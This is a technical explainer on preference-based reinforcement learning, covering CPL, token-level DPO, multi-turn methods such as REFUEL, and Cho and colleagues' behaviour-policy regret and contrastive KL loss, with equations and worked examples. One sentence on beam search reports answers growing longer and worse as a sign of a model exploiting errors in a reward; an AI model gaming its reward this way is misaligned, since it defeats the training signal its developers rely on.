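The main experiments used six tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm problems such as opening a drawer or picking an object out of a bin. For each task, Hejna and colleagues trained a policy until it succeeded about half the time, then recorded 2,500 attempts with added noise. Success rates in these recordings ranged from 16% for pressing a button to 60% for opening a drawer.

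They cut the recordings into segments of 64 steps. The labels came from each segment's regret, calculated using an expert agent trained with the true reward until it always succeeded, and not from people. The "dense" datasets contained 2,500 segments and a comparison of every pair, while the "sparse" ones contained 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons. The robot received the positions of objects in half of the experiments and small images in the other half.

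One baseline imitated all the segments and then only the preferred ones. Another, P-IQL, fitted a reward model and then used a standard method for reinforcement learning from fixed data. A third, PPO, also used a learned reward but could take another 3.84 million steps in the environment. The table averages the success rates over the six tasks.

| Data | Imitation | P-IQL | PPO with practice | CPL |
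|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, dense | 51% | 56% | 60% | 67% |
| Positions, sparse | 51% | 63% | 60% | 68% |
| Images, dense | 53% | 61% | not tested | 65% |
| Images, sparse | 54% | 65% | not tested | 65% |

CPL clearly outperforms P-IQL when the robot's input is positions, but not when the input is images and the comparisons are sparse. CPL also takes less compute. In the image experiments, it trained 2.1 million parameters in 10.2 hours, while P-IQL trained 9.6 million in 16.5 hours. Policies that imitated only the 5% or 10% of attempts with the highest true reward succeeded less than half the time, so CPL did more than copy the best behaviour in the data.

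These conditions suited CPL. The labels followed the regret model that CPL assumes, and each score is the peak of the average learning curve, so a developer would have to know when to stop training to match it. All the segments for a task also came from one policy, so the experiments provide little evidence about datasets that mix segments from several policies, the case that concerns Cho and colleagues.

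Results with real raters were less consistent. Each dataset contained recordings of a simulated walking or hopping robot, with 100 or 500 human comparisons. CPL scored 109 against P-IQL's 89 on one hopping dataset, but 48 against 72 on one walking dataset. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking labels don't fit the regret model because one person produced them by following rules planned in advance. Here they also trained a model to predict the rater's choices between whole segments, and used it to label many more pairs.

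Avoiding value functions is still attractive when data are limited. *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset* builds on CPL for tasks where rewards are rare, because a value function learned from data from these tasks can be too optimistic about situations the data hardly cover.

### Actions that nobody recorded

Like DPO's loss, the CPL loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so training can move probability to actions that no segment contains. In one of the paper's examples, a state has three actions, and raters have compared only the first two, preferring each equally often. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the same loss as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. DPO training at least starts from a reference policy that gives sensible answers.

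To counter this, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\sum_t\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t^+\mid s_t^+) - \lambda\sum_t\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)\right).$$

Lowering both log probabilities by the same amount now raises the loss, because the preferred segment has more weight. With λ at 0.5 and α at 1, the loss in the example rises from 0.69 for both policies to 0.88 for the first and 1.43 for the second.

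The problem looks different when actions are continuous, as they are for a robot arm. The MetaWorld policies chose actions from a bell curve of fixed width, so the log probability of a recorded action was, apart from constants, minus its squared distance from the centre of the curve. Suppose an action is a single number, and raters always prefer a recorded action of 1 to a recorded action of 0. If the centre is at μ, the preferred action's score exceeds the rejected one's by an amount proportional to μ² − (μ − 1)² = 2μ − 1. This grows without limit as μ increases, so the loss pushes the policy towards actions far larger than any in the data. With the asymmetric weight λ, the difference becomes λμ² − (μ − 1)², which is highest at μ = 1/(1 − λ). In the MetaWorld experiments λ was 0.5, which would stop the policy at 2, still beyond both recorded actions.

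The correction favours recorded actions even when an unrecorded one would be better, and it slightly changes the policy that would be learned from unlimited data. With two actions, α at 1 and a true advantage gap of 1, the correct probability of the better action is 0.73, but the modified loss is lowest at 0.75. Hejna and colleagues also tried adding an imitation term or a reference policy, and found that the asymmetric weight worked most consistently.

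### What remains of the shaping term

CPL's derivation also shows what can go wrong when raters judge by something other than optimal advantage. With a reference policy in the objective, the relation between policy and reward is

$$\alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big] - V^*(s).$$

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage again, with V*(s) as the shaping term b(s). Raters who judge by it give the learner exactly what it needs. Raters who judge by the rewards they saw do not, unless the values cancel. Without discounting, adding up a segment that runs from s₀ to s_T gives

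$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = \sum_t \alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V^*(s_0) - V^*(s_T) + \sum_t\Big(V^*(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big]\Big).$$

When every transition is deterministic, the values of the intermediate states cancel. The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better or worse each new state was than the average of those that could have followed. For two complete answers to the same prompt, the starting values are equal and the final values and luck terms are zero, so only the log ratios remain and the DPO loss is correct.

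A two-turn conversation shows what happens otherwise. In the first turn, the model either asks the user a question or guesses what the user wants. In the second, it gives a good or a bad answer. After a question, a good answer earns a reward of 3 and a bad one earns 1. After a guess, the rewards are 1 and −1. The reference policy chooses between the two options with equal probability in each turn, and α is 1. The value of the conversation is 2.43 after a question and 0.43 after a guess. The best policy asks a question 88% of the time, and gives the good answer 88% of the time whether it asked or guessed.

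| Behaviours compared | Difference in return | Difference in log ratios under the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversations: question and good answer, or guess and good answer | 2 | 2 |
| First turns only: question or guess | 0 | 2 |
| Second turns only: good answer after a question, or good answer after a guess | 2 | 0 |

DPO gives the right result when raters compare whole conversations. If they see only the first turns and judge by the rewards so far, they have no preference, and DPO teaches the model to ask half the time. If they see only the second turns, they prefer the one that started from a better position, even though the model chose equally well in both.

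Luck can cause the same problem when raters compare complete conversations. Suppose the model has no choice in the first turn, and the user then gives one of two equally likely replies. After the lucky reply, a good answer earns 3 and a bad one earns 1. After the unlucky reply, they earn 1 and −1. A rater who compares two conversations with good answers will prefer the luckier one 88% of the time. If the dataset contains only such pairs, DPO's loss is lowest when the good answer is 7.4 times as likely after the lucky reply as after the unlucky one. The model then gives the unlucky user a good answer at most 14% of the time. Other comparisons would raise this number, but the best policy, which gives both users the good answer 88% of the time, doesn't fit the labels. It would fit them if the raters ignored luck, which the optimal advantage excludes.

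### Text as a sequence of tokens

A language model's answer is a sequence of decisions, one for each token. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Each action then fully determines the next state, and both answers in a preference pair start from the same prompt and finish with an end token, so all the extra terms vanish.

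The log probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so this derivation leads back to the ordinary DPO loss, and developers can train token by token without changing anything. But each token's log ratio can now be interpreted as an optimal advantage for some reward, which shows how much that token helped or hurt the answer's prospects. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can in principle learn the best policy for any reward defined on tokens, even though the raters only judge whole answers.

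They looked for signs of this in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on summaries of Reddit posts. They changed the summary of a post about a job interview to include a much higher salary and a management position. The trained model gave low scores to the tokens with the false statements, and its scores for the rest of the summary barely changed. This single example doesn't show how often the model finds the right tokens.

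If each token's score already accounts for what comes later, searching for a more probable answer should also find a better one. In a test on 256 prompts, keeping five candidate texts at each step instead of one improved the win rate by 10–15%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Keeping more than five made the answers much longer and worse, which is a common sign that a model is exploiting errors in a reward.

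The training data still determine how close the learned token scores come to the true advantages. *TokenRatio* argues that splitting a comparison of whole answers into tokens does not establish whether the policy is optimal after each partial text. It instead assumes a Bradley–Terry model for the choice of each next token and derives a loss that still needs only comparisons of whole answers.

### Users and tools bring luck back

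In a conversation, the model writes only part of the text. A user may answer the same question in many ways, and a search engine may return different pages from one day to the next. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) derives the same leftover luck term and shows that developers can ignore it when the same input always gets the same response, because the term is then zero. This is normally the case when a computer runs mathematical code.

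Xiong and colleagues extend DPO to models that use a code interpreter. They add up the log ratios of everything the model writes and leave out the text that the interpreter returns, since the model didn't choose it. They trained models over several rounds, using fresh attempts at maths problems and labelling them by whether the final answer was correct. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already learned from worked solutions rose from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set. They warn that the same loss is biased for chats with people. Correcting it would require estimating a value function, which brings back much of the machinery that DPO removes.

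Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, try to keep the simple loss by changing the penalty. The new penalty compares how often two policies reach each combination of state and action, instead of comparing their choices in each state. The normalising constant is then the same for every state. Trajectories of different lengths would still contain different multiples of it, so the method divides each trajectory's score by a measure of its length. The resulting loss is DPO's with larger weights on early actions.

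In a test with noisy rejected trajectories, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with this loss achieved an average reward of 0.666 on a simulated shopping site, compared with 0.641 with DPO. On familiar household tasks, DPO did better, with 0.474 against 0.433. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is only an approximation in general. The ideal solution to their objective might require lucky replies from the environment to occur more often, which an agent cannot bring about by changing its own behaviour.

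Other researchers abandon the direct loss. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) also uses comparisons of whole conversations, but estimates a kind of Q function from them, so that each action's score reflects its long-term consequences.

### Two endings to the same conversation

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduces REFUEL, a method that averages out luck. REFUEL also addresses a problem with the common practice of training a model only on the last reply of recorded conversations, whose earlier replies came from another model. When the trained model talks to a user, its own earlier replies lead to situations it never saw in training.

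Each round of REFUEL begins with the current model, π_t, holding conversations with a simulated user. The algorithm picks a random turn, takes the conversation up to that point as the state s, and has the model write two replies, y and y′. The model and the simulated user then continue both versions to the end, and a reward model scores the two complete conversations, R and R′. Training minimises the average of

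$$\left(\alpha\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\right] - (R - R')\right)^2.$$

Both replies start from the same state, so the state's value cancels. The difference R − R′ is noisy, but its average is the true difference between the replies' Q-values under the current model, and squared error is lowest at the average. If one reply is worth 1 more than the other, and users' reactions randomly add or subtract 2, the loss is still lowest at a gap of 1.

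These are the Q-values of the current model, not of the best possible one, so one round only improves the model and more rounds are needed. Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL can do about as well as any policy whose conversations the training data cover, if it predicts the differences accurately.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for two rounds on conversations of up to five turns, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 simulating the user. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's replies with the original model's on 500 prompts. The table also includes REBEL, which uses the same squared loss but was designed for single replies.

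| Method | Earlier turns written by | Turns trained | Win rate, turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average, all five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Dataset | Last | 51.2% | 42.6% | 46.8% | 45.8% |
| REBEL | Current model | Last | 55.2% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| REBEL, extended | Dataset | All | 58.3% | 53.8% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| REFUEL | Current model | All | 55.2% | 58.8% | 58.6% | 56.6% |
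| Llama 3.1 70B, no extra training | – | – | 70.4% | 61.0% | 55.4% | 61.2% |

DPO on recorded conversations made the model worse. REFUEL's lead over the two versions of REBEL suggests that training on the model's own conversations and training every turn both help, although with 500 prompts each win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points. REFUEL was far behind the much larger Llama model in the first turn but ahead of it in the fourth and fifth.

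REFUEL needs a reward model, and its data are harder to collect from people than ordinary comparisons. A developer can restart a simulated user from the middle of a conversation, but a real user who has seen one reply can't react to the other as if for the first time. In a second test, Gao and colleagues used questions that people had written in advance, so they did not depend on the model's replies. REFUEL again had the highest win rate on both datasets, at 82.8% and 79.6%, against 80.2% and 73.4% for the next best method.

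### Preference training for agents in 2026

Researchers working on agents have recently tried to make the comparisons more specific. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) applies DPO to whole runs of a tool-using model and notes that one label for many steps gives only coarse supervision. A failed run may contain many good decisions, and the loss lowers the probability of all of them.

*Agentic-DPO* (2026) compares single actions instead. At a state from an expert's trajectory, it treats the expert's action as preferred and the action that the model in training would take as rejected. Both actions start from the same state, so that state's value cancels, and the comparison ends before chance can affect it. The method needs no raters, reward model or fresh runs in the environment, but it relies on the expert's action being better, so training will discourage the model's action even when it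 is equally good.

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) builds preference pairs from the points where recorded runs diverge and filters them using annotations of which actions were correct, which left only 161 pairs. On 375 customer-service tasks from the benchmark tau2-bench, a guide to which tools to use in which order raised the average reward from 0.304 to 0.338, and adding DPO raised it to 0.355. Most of DPO's gain came from airline and retail tasks. In the telecom tasks, about half of the runs ran out of steps before the agent carried out any action.

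## Why comparisons can mislead when the behaviour policy is unknown

CPL assumes that raters judge each action as though the best policy took over afterwards. In a real recording, the policy that took the action usually carries on, and it may do badly. A robot can grip a block well and then toss it onto the floor, and a rater who watched the whole attempt may reject all of it, including the grip. Cho and colleagues argue that a learner will misread such labels unless it knows which policy was acting. Their argument has four steps:

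1. Preference data often come from several policies, some of them far from optimal.
2. What happens in a recording depends on both the policy and chance.
3. Without a record of the policy, the learner treats every recording as the work of the optimal policy. It then has to attribute to chance the differences that the policies caused.
4. The learner therefore misjudges which states and actions are good.

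They call this error *likelihood mismatch*.

### An example with two states

In Cho and colleagues' example, a poor policy scores 10 from state 2 and less from state 1, while the optimal policy scores 20 from state 1 and less from state 2. They don't specify the two lower scores, so the values in the table, 0 for the poor policy and 10 for the optimal one, are filled in for illustration.

| | From state 1 | From state 2 |
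|---|---|---|
| Poor policy | 0 | 10 |
| Optimal policy | 20 | 10 |

An agent that can learn to act well should prefer state 1. But if the optimal policy made only 40% of the recordings, and raters always prefer the higher score, state 1 wins only 40% of its comparisons with state 2. To a learner that assumes the optimal policy made every recording, state 1 appears to give a score of 20 with a probability of 0.4 and 0 otherwise. That averages 8, so the learner chooses state 2 and gets half the score it could have had. With policy labels, it could learn that state 1 wins every time the optimal policy continues from there.

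The mistake comes from treating a poor policy as optimal, not from mixing policies. If the poor policy had made all the recordings, state 2 would win every comparison, and the learner would reach the same wrong conclusion with no conflicting labels to indicate a problem.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) extend this work to text in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They credit the 2025 paper with showing that likelihood mismatch leads to "MDP indistinguishability", meaning that preference data alone cannot distinguish different environments. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an environment.) The preprint of the 2025 paper and Cho and colleagues' conference slides contain the two-state example and an informal argument, but no theorem to this effect.

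The example can be changed, though, so that the comparisons can't distinguish two environments. Suppose the dataset stores only the starting states and the raters' choices. In one environment, the score from state 1 depends on skill, as in the table. In the other, it is 20 with a probability of 0.4 and 0 otherwise, whatever the agent does. If the optimal policy made 40% of the recordings, both environments produce the same comparisons, but the agent should choose state 1 if skill matters and state 2 if it doesn't. Either policy labels or a record of the actions that followed state 1 would let us tell the environments apart.

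### Behaviour-policy regret and optimal advantage

The remedy that Cho and colleagues propose starts from a different score for each action. *Behaviour-policy regret* is the value of acting optimally minus the value of taking the recorded action and then continuing with the behaviour policy π:

$$\mathrm{Reg}^\pi(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Adding and subtracting Q*(s, a) splits it into two costs:

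$$\mathrm{Reg}^\pi(s,a) = \underbrace{V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)}_{\text{cost of this action}} + \underbrace{Q^*(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)}_{\text{cost of later mistakes}}.$$

The return lost by taking this action is the negative of the optimal advantage. Knox and colleagues use "regret" to mean only this loss, as do Hejna and colleagues. The return lost through later mistakes is zero if the behaviour policy is optimal, and otherwise depends on that policy.

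The block task shows the difference. The table ignores the entropy bonus.

| Action | Optimal advantage | Regret, careful program | Regret, hasty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip | 0 | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| Carry | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Carrying and tossing both end the attempt, so there are no later mistakes to count. Gripping is the only action available when the block is on the table, so it can't be a bad choice. It still has positive regret because the program may toss the block afterwards, and the hasty program does so three times as often.

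Both scores average over chance, so neither rewards a lucky toss.

Cho and colleagues add up the regrets of all the steps in a segment, which can count the same mistake more than once. When the hasty program grips the block and then tosses it, the grip's regret of 0.225 is the expected loss from a later toss, and the toss itself adds 0.4. In a long segment, a mistake near the end can raise the regret of every step before it. Optimal advantage counts each mistake once, at the step where it happens.

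The paper also gives reasons to prefer regret to reward that don't depend on the behaviour policy. In 5,000 samples from a simulated bin-picking task, the reward came mainly at the end, while regret was spread over all the steps, so it contained more information about unfinished segments. Regret also stays the same when a shaping term changes the reward. But optimal advantage has this invariance too, and it scores each decision as it happens. These are good arguments against judging segments by partial return, but they don't show that the learner needs a policy label.

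### Can the learner separate policy from chance by itself?

A dataset can easily combine data from several policies. Kim and colleagues built one with answers from four language models of different sizes. They stored the probability each model gave to every token it wrote, which takes little extra computation if done during generation. Older datasets often lack this information, and a person steering a robot by hand has no list of action probabilities to store.

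The claim that the learner must confuse policy with chance is more doubtful, because recordings normally include the actions. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of attempts by the careful and hasty programs, and 70% of these attempts succeed once the block is in the gripper. A learner that ignored the actions might put this rate down to chance and value gripping at 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525, when it is worth 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 to a robot that always carries. But the learner can use the actions to estimate that carrying works 90% of the time and tossing 50%, whichever program is in control. It can therefore discover that the robot should always carry, without knowing which program made any of the recordings.

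Wang and Zhou, of the University of California, Irvine, take a model-based approach of this kind. Their algorithm learns from a fixed set of preferences over trajectories and plans conservatively. They prove that, under certain conditions, it can compete with the best policy the data cover.

Comparing recorded actions can mislead if a program chose them using information that the recording leaves out. Suppose one program weighs each block and tosses only the light ones, which are easier to throw accurately. If the dataset doesn't include the weights, tossing will look more reliable than it would be for a robot that can't weigh the blocks. Knowing which program made each recording would help expose the problem but would not supply the weights.

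DPO and CPL do not estimate the effects of actions, so they have no model of chance to distort. The objection to them is better framed around the score. CPL's loss assumes that a label reflects Q*. If the label instead reflects Q^π, the loss will penalise an action for mistakes that came later.

### What the rater can know

Whether labels reflect Q^π depends on the rater, who usually sees the segment but not the policy. Identical recordings can have different behaviour-policy regret. If both programs grip the block and carry it to the bin, the total regret is 0.075 for the careful program and 0.225 for the hasty one. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts that raters will prefer the careful program's recording 54% of the time, but raters who can't tell the two videos apart have no way to express that preference.

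Raters might guess the policy from what they see. A rater who initially considers both programs equally likely, and then sees a toss, should be 75% confident that the hasty program is in control. This rater should give the program's next attempt about a 49% chance of success, whichever program is in control. The true chance is 45% for the hasty program and 60% for the careful one. A learner that used the true figure would be assuming the rater had knowledge they didn't have.

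Kim and colleagues give an example in which the rater's expectations decide the result. One unfinished segment follows the best path but has not yet earned any reward, while another leads to a worse outcome. A rater who imagines a good continuation prefers the segment on the best path, but one who imagines a bad continuation may prefer the other. The two-state example works in the same way if raters see only the starting states. An optimist compares 20 with 10 and chooses state 1, while a pessimist compares 0 with 10 and chooses state 2. Here the learner needs to know the policy that the rater imagined, which may have little to do with the one that produced the recording. Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return models the rater's expectations directly, by fitting them from the comparisons.

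If raters judge by optimal advantage, the policy label is irrelevant. This score uses optimal behaviour only as a standard for judging each action, contrary to Cho and colleagues' objection that it implicitly treats every trajectory as the work of the optimal policy. A chess commentator can likewise call a beginner's move a blunder by comparing it with what a strong player could have done, without believing that a strong player made it. Hejna and colleagues' proof for CPL requires raters to apply this standard, but it doesn't require the recorded behaviour to be optimal.

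There appears to be no evidence from human subjects that distinguishes the two views. The delivery-game experiments of Knox and colleagues compared optimal advantage with partial return, neither of which depends on the behaviour policy. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people imagine how events will unfold and compare what happened with what might have happened. This supports the idea that raters look beyond the end of a segment, but it doesn't show that they anticipate what the policy that produced the segment would actually do. Their own experiments used labels from another language model and from an automatic check of mathematical answers, rather than from people.

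The preference labels in Cho and colleagues' experiments came from the value estimates of an agent that had learned to succeed at every attempt, not from people. These estimates predict how well that agent would do after each action, so the preference labels should be close to optimal advantage and should not depend on which policy produced the recording. Any benefit from policy labels in those experiments may therefore have another explanation. For example, policy labels may steer the learner towards programs whose segments tend to win.

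A fairly simple experiment could test how people judge segments. Researchers could have one group of raters watch a careful driver for a while and another group watch a reckless one, then show both groups the same unfinished segments, presented as further drives by the driver they had watched. The groups should make different choices if people judge by behaviour-policy regret, and the same choices if they judge by optimal advantage.

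### When the behaviour policy can matter

When a language model gives a single finished answer and the rater judges it as a whole, there are no later decisions, so no correction for the behaviour policy is needed. The policy can still affect which answers the dataset covers, but not what a given comparison means.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless apply a correction to finished answers by treating every part of an answer as a separate decision. Two models that write the same words can then receive different scores. Kim and colleagues also argue that DPO assumes the policy in training generated the answers, but the derivation of DPO does not assume this for finished answers.

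In a deterministic environment, a policy label also adds no information about how well a finished attempt went, because the recording already contains every decision and its result. Behaviour-policy regret can still differ between programs, because it averages over what the program might have done after each step. Suppose gripping and carrying always work and tossing always fails. If both programs happen to carry the block to the bin, the regret is 0.25 for the careful program and 0.75 for the hasty one. The policy label makes the prediction worse here, because the formula predicts a 62% preference for the careful program's recording although both recordings show the same perfect attempt.

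The behaviour policy can affect preferences more when segments are unfinished, provided that the rater learns something about how they continue. In the setting Kim and colleagues describe, raters see complete trajectories but state preferences about parts of them, so a later mistake can influence how they judge an earlier step.

Automatic labels can depend on the policy by design. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 system, popularised a method in which a language model completes a partial solution to a maths problem several times, and the share of correct answers becomes the label for the latest step. Suppose a strong model would finish correctly 90% of the time after a sound step and 60% after a clumsy one, while a weak model would do so only 30% of the time after the sound step. If the weak model completes the sound step and the strong model completes the clumsy one, the clumsy step gets the higher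 label, 60% against 30%. Correcting this mistake requires a record of which model completed each solution, which may not be the model that wrote the step.

Comparisons can mislead even though text has deterministic transitions, because the later words still depend on which model writes them, and so does a label based on those words. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that likelihood mismatch caused by random transitions doesn't arise in text, and rely on their psychological argument instead.

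The case for policy labels is strongest when transitions are random, the data come from several sources, and the learner sees less than the rater did. In the block task, for example, the robot might also have a clumsy grip that works 65% of the time, while the good grip works 75% of the time. The careful program always uses the clumsy grip, and the hasty program always uses the good one. Attempts with the clumsy grip succeed 0.65 × 0.8 = 52% of the time, and those with the good grip succeed 0.75 × 0.6 = 45% of the time. If raters watch whole attempts but the dataset keeps only the grips, the clumsy grip wins 57% of the comparisons with a clear winner, and the learner will adopt it.

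If the dataset kept whole attempts, the learner could find the mistake without policy labels by estimating how often each grip works and what happens after it. Random transitions would still affect the preference labels if raters judge by results. To model such raters, Knox and colleagues suggest scoring a segment by adding its rewards to the change in state value from its start to its end, without removing the effects of luck. This score depends on the optimal values and on what happened in the segment, but not on the behaviour policy.

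When the dataset contains only the grips, a policy label would show that the careful program is more likely to carry the block afterwards. The learner would still have to work out how much of that program's success came from carrying. To do that, it would need a way to calculate from the policies themselves how much later mistakes reduce success.

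## How contrastive KL regularisation uses the behaviour policy

Cho and colleagues use the action probabilities of the behaviour policy and the optimal policy, but no rewards, to calculate how much a program loses through its later mistakes.

### The cost of later mistakes

From here on, μ is the behaviour policy and π is the policy being trained. As in CPL, the agent receives an entropy bonus for each action, so the optimal policy satisfies α log π*(a|s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

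Suppose μ makes a single decision in state s and the optimal policy makes all the later ones. The expected value, including the bonus, is

$$\sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\big[Q^*(s,a) - \alpha\log\mu(a\mid s)\big] = V^*(s) - \alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The right-hand side follows from replacing Q*(s, a) with V*(s) + α log π*(a|s). Leaving one decision to μ therefore costs α times the KL divergence in that state. If μ makes the next decision too, the same kind of cost arises in the next state, and so on to the end of the task. When the first action is already fixed, the costs start one step later:

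$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^\mu(s,a) = \alpha\,\bar D(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*;s,a), \qquad \bar D(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*;s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{l\ge 1}\gamma^l D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid s_l)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_l)\big)\Big].$$

Cho and colleagues call this the *policy deviation theorem*. D̄, the *sequential KL*, is the expected sum of the divergences in the states that μ goes on to visit.

The table applies the theorem, with α = 0.1, to the careful program's clumsy grip and the hasty program's good grip. The best policy then carries the block 98% of the time. All values include the entropy bonus.

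| | Careful program, clumsy grip | Hasty program, good grip |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the grip works | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| KL divergence from the best policy, block in gripper | 0.46 | 2.46 |
| Value of the grip if the program continues | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Cost of later mistakes | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Value of the grip if the best policy continues | 0.59 | 0.68 |

The penalty in the fourth row is the product of α, the chance that the grip works, and the divergence. Adding it back puts the good grip ahead.

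Mei, Xiao and colleagues had already proved this identity for the values of states in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020). Their version allows random transitions and needs no reference policy, and applying it to the state that follows an action gives the theorem above. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) lists the identity among standard results. Cho and colleagues prove the theorem differently, cite narrower versions for single answers and for text, and put it to a new use in a loss for preference data.

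### The contrastive loss

Behaviour-policy regret is V*(s) − Q^μ(s, a). Its negative is the optimal advantage, α log π*(a|s), minus the cost of later mistakes:

$$-\mathrm{Reg}^\mu(s,a) = \alpha\Big[\log\pi^*(a\mid s) - \bar D(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*;s,a)\Big].$$

Any reward that makes π* optimal has the form α log π*(a|s) + b(s) − γE[b(s′)], where b(s) is a shaping term. This term adds the same amount to Q^μ(s, a) as to V*(s), so it cancels in the regret. The learner can therefore calculate the score from π* and the behaviour policy μ alone.

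As in DPO and CPL, the policy in training takes the place of the unknown π*. The loss for Cho and colleagues' method, PPL, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPL}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\alpha\sum_t\Big\{\log\frac{\pi(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)}{\pi(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)}\;\underbrace{-\,\bar D(\mu^+\|\,\pi;s_t^+,a_t^+) + \bar D(\mu^-\|\,\pi;s_t^-,a_t^-)}_{\text{contrastive KL regularisation}}\Big\}\right)\right],$$

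where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the policies behind the preferred and rejected segments. Without the marked term, this is CPL's loss with γ at 1.

For example, suppose a rater compares two actions, A and B, in the same state, and α and γ are both 1. The optimal policy chooses A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. After A, the behaviour policy acts optimally. After B, it picks each of two options half the time, although the optimal policy would pick the first option 90% of the time. The divergence there is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

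| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| CPL's score (its logarithm) | −0.92 | −0.51 |
| Sequential KL afterwards | 0 | 0.51 |
| Corrected score | −0.92 | −1.02 |

CPL predicts that the rater will prefer A 40% of the time, and the corrected score predicts about 53%. B is the better action, but this policy follows it with poor ones.

Whether CPL or the corrected loss gives the right probability depends on how raters judge. If raters take the policy's later mistakes into account, they choose A 53% of the time. CPL then learns to choose A with probability 0.53, while the corrected loss can find the right value of 0.40. If raters judge by optimal advantage, they choose A 40% of the time. CPL is then correct, and the corrected loss gives A a probability of only 0.29, because it corrects for later mistakes that the raters didn't take into account.

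Both results for the corrected loss assume that the learner already knows the 90/10 split after B. It cannot learn this split from the comparison between A and B, because a policy that chooses A with probability 0.53 and then splits evenly after B has zero sequential KL and so also predicts the 53% exactly. To learn that an even split is wrong, the learner needs comparisons between the two options after B.

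### Towards one policy and away from another

The contrastive term also shapes behaviour in the later states. A lower divergence from μ⁺ raises the preferred segment's score, so training pulls π towards the policy that generated that segment, and it pushes π away from μ⁻, the policy that generated the rejected segment.

Cho and colleagues isolate the pull towards the policies behind preferred segments in a corollary. If negative regret serves as the reward and the agent also receives an entropy bonus, the two log π terms cancel, and the best policy is the one with the lowest sequential KL from the policies that produced the preferred segments. When there are several such policies, the best compromise in each state is their average, weighted by how often each policy visits that state. If the careful and hasty programs contribute equally, the resulting policy carries the block half the time.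 Cho and colleagues acknowledge that convergence to the optimal policy requires the preferred segments to come from optimal behaviour, which is rare in practice.

The push away from μ⁻, the policy behind the rejected segment, is less predictable. Suppose μ⁻ is the hasty program, which tosses the block 75% of the time. Moving away from it means carrying more if π tosses 60% of the time, but tossing even more if π tosses 90% of the time. The divergence from μ⁻ also has no upper limit, so this term alone could keep driving π towards never carrying. The rest of the loss can counteract this. In the experiments on fixed datasets, Cho and colleagues also multiplied the rejected segment's whole score, including its KL term, by CPL's asymmetric weight of 0.5.

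### The algorithm

PPL first builds a dataset and then trains on it:

1. Take two segments and store with each one the probabilities that its behaviour policy gave to the recorded actions. This is the policy label.
2. If these probabilities are unknown, use a pseudo-label, which assumes that the behaviour policy was certain to take each recorded action.
3. Obtain a preference between the segments and store it with the labels.
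4. Train π on batches of these pairs by minimising the loss.

Calculating the exact loss would take far too long. A pair of 64-step segments has 128 steps, and the learner would have to run the behaviour policy from each of them to the end of the task, preferably many times to average out chance. Cho and colleagues therefore look only L steps ahead, drop the discount factor, divide by L, and treat the recorded segment as the only run. The contrastive term at step t becomes

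$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_{t+l}^+\mid s_{t+l}^+)}{\mu^+(a_{t+l}^+\mid s_{t+l}^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_{t+l}^-\mid s_{t+l}^-)}{\mu^-(a_{t+l}^-\mid s_{t+l}^-)}\right].$$

They tried look-aheads of 5, 10 and 20 steps in experiments where the robot could practise.

An estimate from a single recording is noisy. In the example with actions A and B, the divergence after B is 0.51, but one recording gives either −0.59 or 1.61, depending on which option the policy picked. With L at 1, the predicted chance of preferring A is 27% if the policy picked the good option and 77% if it picked the bad one.

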